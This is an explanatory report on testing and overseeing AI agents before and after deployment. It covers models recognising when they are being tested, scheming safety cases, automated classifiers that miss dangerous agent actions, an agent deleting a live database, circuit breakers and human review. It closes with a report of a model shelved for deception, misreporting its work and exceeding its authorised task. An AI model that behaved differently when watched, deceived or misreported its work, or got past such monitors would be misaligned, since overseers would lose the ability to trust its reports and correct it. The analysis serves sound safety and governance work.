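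If 2,000 requests reveal 60 kinds of failure, and 20 of those appear only once, the next request has about a 1% chance of revealing a new kind. When many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not yet appeared.

Testers can estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, but the estimate becomes unreliable if they check it after every case and stop as soon as it looks low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session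 was below 10%.

This takes a lot of work and provides only modest assurance. Only about a fifth of the sessions had scores low enough for the researchers to look for failures in them, so the chance of finding a new kind of failure could never have been much above 20%. Much of the checking can be automated. In one version, an AI grader examined every session and people had to check only 896 instead of 3,045, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

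The bound holds only if the test cases have the same mix as future use, or differ from it in a known way. It therefore covers unforeseen failures in ordinary use, but not those that appear when the company enters a new country or meets a new kind of fraud.

### Tests the system has seen or can recognise

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, which may include published tests and their answers, so a model can score well from memory. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. A company can also write its own test cases from recent records and keep them private. If it runs them on a vendor's model, the contract should prevent the vendor from training on them. Metamorphic changes, such as new names and numbers, can also help detect memorisation. If a model answers a published question correctly but fails the changed version, it has probably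 memorised the answer.

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the tests are kept secret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

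Those models were answering a direct question. To find out whether models notice unprompted, researchers search their written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study, the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But the rate can rise during training, as it did from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run, made public in September 2025. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it rose from 20% to 80%. These rates are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

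It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 paper, summarises conflicting results. In one 2025 study, researchers altered models internally to make them more or less aware of being tested. The models' safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In a 2026 study of openly available reasoning models, adding or removing written remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the models' answers. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, another 2026 paper.

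A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some failures than for others. A model that misreads a blurred receipt will probably misread it whether or not it recognises the test. Recognition matters more for a rule such as a spending limit, which the model might obey during a test and break in real use. To test for that, a company can replay real requests, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do. It can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real use. If similar requests fail more often in real use, recognition is one possible reason.

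### When the test does the damage

Testing an agent that can take real actions may cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test, and misconfigured evaluations reached other real organisations that year. The risk is greatest in an adaptive search, because its purpose is to make the system do something dangerous.

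The test environment should contain nothing that would matter if the system damaged it. An agent that issues refunds, for example, gets invented customers, accounts without money and passwords that work nowhere else. It can connect only to the network addresses that the test needs. Before the test begins, someone should try to reach a blocked address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails, because a setting that looks correct may not work. Someone also has to watch the test, be able to stop it, and delete the accounts and cancel the passwords afterwards.

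These precautions make the test less realistic and easier for a model to recognise. One compromise is to run the agent alongside the people who already do the work. The agent receives each real request and records what it would do, but employees make the decision. The company gets novel inputs of the ordinary and shifted kinds as they arrive, and can compare the two decisions without putting any customer's money at risk. But it doesn't learn the consequences of the agent's actions, such as how a customer replies to a wrong refusal. To learn those, the company has to let the agent act on some real requests, starting with refunds small enough that the company can afford to lose the money.

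## Checking and limiting actions automatically

An agent that acts on real requests can do harm within seconds, so its safeguards have to work just as fast. Software can check each action before it takes effect, as a human reviewer would. It can also limit the agent's total activity, such as the money it pays out in an hour, without checking each action.

### A classifier and people on the same commands

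In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, paid testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the automated classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other two numbers:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
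| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers added so little mainly because they stopped few commands overall, but also because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier stopped and only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%). If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

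If more careful reviewers stopped 60% of what the classifier missed, the two together would stop about 96%. But a reviewer who catches 60% of all seeded errors may catch far fewer of the ones the software misses. A company that wants people as a second check should therefore test them on errors its software has missed.

Claude Code now turns the classifier on by default in interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

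### False alarms when most actions are harmless

The workload a check creates depends mostly on false alarms, so the detection rate is a poor guide to it. In an earlier evaluation, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so any that nobody noticed are missing.

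The table applies these rates to an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. It also shows a more cautious first pass, which Anthropic measured separately, and the participants in Yan's study who approved every action.

| Check | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
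| Cautious first pass alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
| People in Yan's study | 6.0 | 4.0 | 589 | 1% |

The cautious pass stops one more dangerous action a day than the classifier, but it also raises about 800 more false alarms a day. If a person spent 3 minutes on each stopped action, the classifier would create about 2.4 hours of work a day and the cautious pass about 43. The classifier would still let through more than 600 dangerous actions a year.

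The last column depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. If one action in 100,000 were dangerous, the classifier would still raise 40 false alarms a day but stop a dangerous action only about once every 12 days. A reviewer would see roughly 480 false alarms for each real one.

In Claude Code, a person does not have to read most of the actions that the classifier blocks. The agent is notified of the block and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one more attempt. A company whose agent pays refunds may not be able to rely on this, because there is often no other way to pay a customer.

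Other automated reviewers have a much worse trade-off. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes a code-checking tool that caught 76% of faulty programs but wrongly flagged 50% of sound ones. Relaxing its rules cut false alarms to 20% but also cut detection to 42%. Many of the false alarms concerned code that worked but broke a stricter standard, such as a requirement to handle every possible error. A company can therefore change a tool's false alarm rate by changing what it counts as acceptable code.

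The choice of test cases matters just as much. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which Anthropic's classifier missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions, and 36.8% of actions fell outside what the classifier checks. At an 81% miss rate, the agent in the table would complete 8 of its 10 dangerous actions every day. A company that plans to rely on such a check should test it with seeded errors from its own work, as it would test human reviewers.

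Automated review is at least fast and cheap. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an AI approver for coding agents took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost about 2 cents per task. Human reviewers who spent 3 minutes on each action would need 500 hours to review one day's work at 10,000 actions a day.

### What happens in ordinary use

In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common with the classifier than with manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%), and the difference held at every level of severity. These results are harder to interpret than the laboratory ones because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data.

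The difference could also arise because the safety systems flag sessions at different rates in the two modes. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 24 in each involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in classifier mode. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions, or assign users to a mode at random.

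Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. On its own, this figure is no better evidence than a human approval rate, because false alarms alone could produce it. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

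### Several automated reviewers

If one automated reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions, three would all miss the same one only about once in 750, if their mistakes were independent. Emre Kazim, whose company sells AI governance software, argues for having AI systems watch other AI systems in a SiliconANGLE opinion article, *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He responds to the worry that this is like letting the police govern themselves by proposing that the watching system be kept separate from the one it watches and that people set the rules and thresholds.

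Separate systems can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The correction for repeated test runs applies here too:

effective number of judges = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The overlap was larger in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where nine judges were worth about two independent ones. The best judge alone did better than the whole panel, because the weaker judges outvoted it with errors they shared.

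Using a second reviewer from another company helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. Using a different kind of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. If every available reviewer misses the same 5% of dangerous actions, adding more of these reviewers still stops at most 95%.

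When any reviewer can stop an action, adding reviewers adds false alarms even if detection barely improves. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI model read programs eight times, and a defect counted as found if any reading would have blocked the program. A new instruction raised detection from 33 of 110 defects to 67, but also raised the false alarm rate by about 21 percentage points. A company should therefore add a reviewer only if tests show that it catches errors the existing ones miss, and should count its false alarms in the same tests.

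### Manheim's safety envelopes

An organisation can also limit the harm from errors that no reviewer catches by setting a safety envelope, a set of bounds within which a system may act without permission. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) starts from a dilemma about having a human in the loop. Manheim considers people critical because machine-learning systems fail in ways they do not detect. An adversary can design inputs to mislead a system, and a system can keep operating without detecting that its circumstances have changed.

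Manheim also considers the arrangement impractical. Companies use machine learning largely because it is faster and cheaper than people and makes better use of large amounts of data. A system that has to wait for a person loses much of that advantage, and simple automation of pre-defined choices might do as well. If the system doesn't wait, the person has no real control. Manheim was writing about narrow systems. Current agents cope much better with changes of context, but they are still faster than people.

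His first way out is an envelope that someone can prove to be safe. The example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. The software may drive however it likes as long as it keeps certain distances. In particular, it must be able to stop without hitting the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as is physically feasible. A simplified version of the rule for two cars travelling at the same speed is:

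minimum gap = v × t + v²/(2 × own braking) − v²/(2 × front car's braking)

Here v is the speed and t is the time before the following car starts to brake. If the speed is 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the following car responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 15 + 75 − 56 = 34 metres. People can know that this distance is enough without understanding how the driving software makes its decisions.

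The proof holds only if its numbers are right. If worn brakes slow the following car at only 3 m/s², it needs about 109 metres, and a car that keeps 34 will crash. The guarantee that no cars collide also assumes that every car obeys the rules. Manheim therefore limits this method to systems whose dynamics people fully know. Nobody can prove in this way that the company pays only what it owes, because that depends on whether customers are telling the truth. But the payment software can guarantee that the agents pay out no more than $20,000 an hour, if every payment goes through it. This limits the losses from the agents' mistakes, though it doesn't improve their decisions.

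Manheim's second method is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts a system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It needs no model of how the system works, so almost anyone can build one, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. For example, a market can go badly wrong without prices reaching the threshold. Claude Code has a small circuit breaker that makes it go back to asking the user to approve actions after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

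### Bounds that people revise

Manheim himself proposes a dynamic safety envelope, which lies between the other two. Automated systems monitor the conditions in which the AI operates and set the bounds, possibly with help from people. The AI acts freely within those bounds. People only have to keep up with changes in the wider situation, which are usually slower than the AI's individual decisions.

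He illustrates this with software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could feed it messages designed to make it ban accounts of the opponent's choosing. Under a dynamic envelope, a statistical test checks for sudden changes in how the accounts behave. When it detects one, the software either stops and waits for a person or leaves the new data out of its training until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer has time to compare the change with data from other sources. If the same shift appears everywhere, it is probably a general trend and not an attack. The envelope can also include fixed rules, such as never banning certain types of account without review.

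Manheim suggested that an industry consortium or a regulator, rather than the people who run the AI, could set the bounds, though they would have to agree on how cautious to be. He knew of no existing system of this kind and claimed only that it could make AI marginally safer. The method depends on detecting the change. An opponent who alters the accounts slowly may never set off the test, and a test sensitive enough to detect such slow changes would raise more false alarms. The method also doesn't help with a single harmful action that looks normal.

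At the refund company, software could estimate the usual hourly refund total for each country and halt refunds in any country that goes well above it. Staff would widen the bounds before the January returns and narrow them for a newly opened market. The agents must not be able to change the bounds.

### How stock exchanges halt trading

Stock exchanges have used both fixed and moving limits for years. US exchanges halt all share trading together when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the thresholds, with the resulting levels here for an index that closed at 5,000:

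| Fall | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | At least 15 minutes' halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | At least 15 minutes' halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,000 | No more trading that day, whatever the time |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so a market that hovers around a 7% fall does not keep stopping and starting. After a halt, trading in each share resumes through an auction that sets a new price.

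A separate rule covers individual shares. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that software sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This 15-second countdown began 97,195 times in 2025 and led to a pause in only 11.1% of cases, so the delay prevented nearly nine out of ten interruptions.

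These bands resemble Manheim's dynamic envelope, although a fixed formula moves them without assessing the context. Because they follow the price, they can miss a steady decline. A share that loses 4% every five minutes might never touch its 5% band, yet it would lose 39% in an hour. The market-wide halt measures from the previous day's close, so it captures the full size of a slow fall. A company can likewise use both kinds of limit, with one set relative to the last few hours and another fixed for the month.

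People revise these limits at a human pace. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), exchanges expect to apply price bands of at least 20% to overnight trading from December 6, 2026, without automatic pauses. An exchange may still choose to halt trading in a share. The exchanges will collect data on how this arrangement works and then propose permanent rules.

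A halt can work even when it is too short for anyone to think about what to do. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, one firm's program sold about $1.9 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 while their price was plunging. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the regulators' report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with leading to the market's recovery. The company had an interest in saying so, and we cannot tell from a single episode what would have happened without the pause.

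The same crash suggests that partial limits can be risky. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share, but other exchanges did not use it. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators suspected that this made the disruption worse. A refund cap that covers bank transfers but not gift cards has a similar gap.

### Side effects of a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 with a threshold of only 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and regulators quickly abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

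One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which investors who fear a halt sell before it happens and so push the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled this effect mathematically and compared the model with trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the threshold, volatility and trading rose and further falls became more likely, as the model predicted. Two limits may also reinforce each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found, in a small group of shares, that the magnet effect of a share's own price limit grew six-fold when the whole market came within 3% of its threshold.

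Other researchers disagree about how well the American rule worked in March 2020, when it halted trading four times in ten days. Four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back just before the halts and that prices were steadier afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without halts.

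Chen's advice that a threshold should be wide compared with normal variation, and should respond to direct signs of malfunction where possible, applies beyond markets. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in theory, that halting on high volatility has milder side effects than halting at a set price. For the refund company, two payments for the same order are a better reason to stop than a high volume of refunds.

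The magnet effect occurs only when people know the threshold and would lose something in a halt. Customers who don't know about an hourly cap will not rush to beat it. Employees who learn that refunds stop at $20,000 might push their own customers' requests through first. An agent might also rush to beat the cap if its instructions mention it and the agent is rewarded for finishing tasks.

### Spending caps, rate limits and delays

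A rate limit restricts how many actions a system can take in a given time, and so reduces the damage done before a person steps in:

largest loss = rate limit × time until someone steps in × largest single payment

The refund company's agents normally carry out 1,000 actions an hour, and the employee watching them needs 8 minutes to stop them. With a limit of 1,500 actions an hour, faulty agents can complete at most 200 in that time. If each action could be a $500 refund, the company could lose $100,000. An hourly spending cap of $20,000 reduces the possible loss to that amount, and it works even if the employee doesn't notice the problem.

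If the $20,000 hourly cap resets on the hour, the agents can pay out $20,000 at 1:59 and another $20,000 at 2:00. A rolling cap, which always counts the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. The cap should also cover all agents together, because ten agents with separate caps of $20,000 can pay out $200,000 an hour.

The company can use past records to decide how tight to make the cap. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a cap that ordinary business exceeds in 1% of hours would halt refunds about 88 times a year. Staff would soon raise it or learn to override it without checking. To keep false halts to about one a year, the company needs a cap that ordinary business exceeds in no more than about one hour in 10,000. It will not have enough data to measure so rare an event, but it can start with a cap well above the busiest hour on record and accept the larger possible loss.

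Delays help with actions that do no harm until they take effect. For example, the company might wait a day before sending money to a bank account that a customer has just added. But waiting is useful only if a person or software can discover the mistake in the meantime. If customers report half of all wrongly closed accounts within a day and nine-tenths within a week, waiting a week before deleting their data prevents far more harm than waiting a day. The drawback is that honest customers have to wait too.

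### Actions that can be undone

The other way to limit the damage is to make actions reversible. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites an AI Incident Database entry about PocketOS, where an AI coding agent reportedly deleted a live database. Approval does not always prevent this kind of loss. *Shall We Approve?* describes two cases in which Anthropic's classifier allowed exactly the command the user had requested, which also destroyed code or data. A person reviewing the command would probably have allowed it too.

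With a recent copy of the data, either mistake would be only a nuisance. The copy has to be stored where the agent cannot change or delete it, and staff have to practise restoring it, because a backup that has never been restored may not work. If the company copies its database every six hours, it would lose at most six hours of work to a mistake, and three on average.

Undoing an action also takes time and depends on what has happened since. The company can cancel a wrong refund before the bank sends it, but afterwards it has to ask the customer for the money. If an agent changes 5,000 addresses and the warehouse ships 300 parcels before anyone notices, restoring the old addresses does not bring back the parcels. Some actions cannot be undone at all, such as e-mailing one customer's medical records to another customer, who then reads them.

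The limits on an action should therefore depend on how easily it can be undone. An agent can edit a draft freely if the software keeps every earlier version. The software might wait a week before deleting a customer's account, and might require a person's approval every time the agent tries to send confidential data outside the company.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped system often does harm, though all of the above assumes that it doesn't. A trading halt traps investors in positions that they may urgently need to sell, and in Chen's model the fear of being trapped causes the magnet effect. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in more danger than one that continues to the next exit. An agent halted halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave some records in both and others in neither.

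The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system should do when it reaches a limit. The car might slow down and pull over. The agent moving records could finish the current batch or return every record to its original place. The refund company could keep paying refunds below $50 and hold the rest, so that most customers notice nothing.

People rely on some systems every minute. If an insurer's software both approves and rejects claims, halting it entirely could delay urgent treatment, while halting only the rejections would mainly cost the insurer money. A breaker can stop the harmful function alone if the designers have separated the two.

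The automated reviewer can also go offline, leaving the agent to either continue unchecked or wait. In Claude Code, a session that cannot use the classifier starts with manual approval instead. This works when a programmer is at their desk, but overnight there may be nobody to approve actions. An agent that deletes old files can wait until morning without harm, but for one that blocks attacks on a hospital's network, it may be safer to continue with a short list of actions that people have approved in advance.

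A breaker should not depend on a number that outsiders can easily push up, because some of them may want the system to stop. If 200 complaints in an hour halt the refund agents, a competitor that discovers this can shut them down by filing complaints. The restart needs limits as well. Until someone has found the cause, the company can bring back one agent with a tenth of the usual cap, so that it loses at most $2,000 in the first hour if the fault is still there.

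## Deciding on deployment and who answers for it

Tests, wargames, drills and automatic limits provide evidence about a system, but someone has to decide whether that evidence justifies using the system. Safety-critical industries set out their reasons for deploying a system in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Any organisation can write a shorter version for its own AI systems.

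### Writing the argument

The argument starts with a claim that testing could show to be false. For a refund agent, the claim specifies the version of the agent, the requests it will handle, the period covered, and how much harm the company will accept, rather than just saying that the agent is safe. The argument then presents the evidence and explains why each result supports the claim, for example that the test cases closely resemble real requests.

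The writers then list the defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the claim or mean that the evidence doesn't support it. For example, the agent may have recognised the test, or the vendor may have changed the model since then. For each defeater, the writers either show that it does not apply or state how much risk remains and who accepts it.

The last part of the argument gives the conditions for withdrawing the system. The company should write these before launch, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad figure.

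### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of people who write a case for their own product.

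Google DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, such as knowing how people monitor it. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked both abilities, and by this argument lacking either one would prevent it from causing severe harm.

The first step relies on human oversight. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so it would also stop an AI model that lacks exceptional stealth. Barrett and his co-authors object that Google DeepMind never explains in its case what this supervision consists of, including who reviews the model's work, who can refuse approval, how quickly anyone can step in and how they would shut the model down. AI models also work faster than employees and produce more than people can read,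 and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, Knight Capital, is weaker because they define severe harm as a loss of at least $1 billion, and Knight lost less than half of that.

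Their second major criticism is that Google DeepMind relied only on testing the product. Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. The test software may have faults, or the model may tamper with it. And no test of a model can show that managers will keep paying for safeguards, or that the people running the tests are competent.

Testing also cannot provide enough certainty when a failure would be catastrophic. Barrett and colleagues say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test a second. Google DeepMind had 11 tests of situational awareness, nine of which checked whether the model would notice it had to change a configuration file.

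None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. Google DeepMind may also have some of the missing details in private documents. Still, a decision-maker who received only the published case could not have known what they were approving. "Internal deployment" might have meant one research team or Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

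### Moving responsibility away from the last reviewer

When a system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone if they had little control over the failure. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples include the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off because it did not work alongside Uber's software. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver was looking down just before the crash and may deserve some of the blame, but she did not design a job that required her to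 watch a mostly reliable machine and take over in an instant.

Blame can fall on the manufacturer instead of the operator. Elish notes that this happened after the Therac-25 accidents, partly because investigators had months to look for the cause before the public heard about the accidents. She studied public perceptions of a few famous accidents, so her work does not show how often operators take the blame unfairly. It does give organisations a reason to record, before anything goes wrong, who made each design decision.

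Official policy can make misplaced blame more likely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and found two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. Leaders and vendors can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigation and said facial recognition had not failed, even though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

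Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the agency can trust the algorithm and how much the decision requires discretion, meaning judgment about individual circumstances:

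| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also run experiments showing that they can, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the work. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, which the public or an elected body must approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

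Much of Green's evidence concerns older tools such as risk scores for defendants, and the Swedish mammography trial has since shown that specialists can work well with AI. But the trial also supports his proposal, because it tested whether radiologists and AI work well together instead of assuming that they would. At the second stage, a council can approve a popular tool that treats a minority unfairly. A private company has no voters, so it would need another way to give customers or workers a say.

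Vague language can hide the absence of such evidence. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people, much as "greenwashing" makes products look environmentally friendly. They suggest three questions, which are quick to ask any vendor: whether the person helps to train the system or to make decisions, what effect that person has, and what evidence there is of that effect. They don't measure how common misleading claims are, and they draw on Green's work, so the paper provides little independent support for his argument.

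In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro extends the case for moving responsibility to cover the use of force. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat may involve a white van, and who have to judge each van by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. He argues that a model can learn these cues if they are consistent enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

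Someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept in order to harm fewer civilians. Suppose 2 of 100 white vans carry explosives. If a system detects 90% of dangerous vans and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, it will flag about 2 dangerous vans and 10 harmless ones. A stricter setting that detects 50% and wrongly flags 1% will flag about one of each. Santoro wants senior people to choose the setting in advance and answer for it, while operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing. Engineers, buyers and commanders would all be accountable, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, as in existing military law.

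His argument is strongest when the operator knows no more than the system. But a soldier who sees children climb into the van may know something the system's sensors missed. Also, operators who watch only for patterns may not notice a fault until it has killed several people.

### Reasons to keep a person

Dignity is one reason to have a person decide even when a system is perfectly accurate. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. That objection does not depend on the algorithm being wrong, so no accuracy test can answer it. But a doctor who signs a denial in about a second, as at Cigna, shows the patient no more respect than software does, so dignity is a reason to require a person's attention and not only a signature.

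Discretion matters when goals conflict or when nobody foresaw the circumstances. A social worker may have to weigh a child's safety against the harm of an investigation. Two good social workers may disagree, so testers can't score such decisions against a correct answer. They can check whether a system treats similar cases alike, but discretion is partly the ability to notice when similar cases differ in an important way. Players in a wargame can find situations where a rule produces a cruel result, which the organisation can then send to a person, but they won't think of every such situation.

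Green argues that algorithms cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. This applies less to current AI models, which can read a person's explanation and take it into account. The remaining question is who has the authority to choose between conflicting goals. In a democracy, people can question an official about that choice and remove those responsible for it.

The right to be heard means people can learn of a decision against them, see the reasons, and give their side to someone who can change it. An appeal can provide all of this if it comes in time. A customer can wait two days for a refund, but a patient who needs treatment this week cannot wait months for an appeal. For urgent or irreversible decisions, people have to be heard before the decision is made, or it must not take effect until the appeal is over.

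Appeals are much worse at correcting errors. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal its denials, and nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour. An organisation that relies on appeals to find errors will therefore see a small and biased sample of them.

Lawful authority over force is the hardest of these reasons for human control to satisfy by other means, because someone killed in an attack cannot appeal the decision. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Tests can estimate how often a weapon would choose the wrong target, and wargames can help commanders write the rules for its use, but neither can provide the authority for a particular attack or reveal that circumstances have changed.

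Santoro would reply that commanders exercise this authority in advance, through the rules they build into the system. That is reasonable for missile defence, where nobody has time to consider each incoming missile. It is less convincing for a planned strike on a building, when an officer has an hour and a separate source of information. When a person has neither time nor information, their approval is not a real check, and the commander who switched the system on should answer for what it does.

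### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can change a deployment decision even at a company under strong commercial pressure. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

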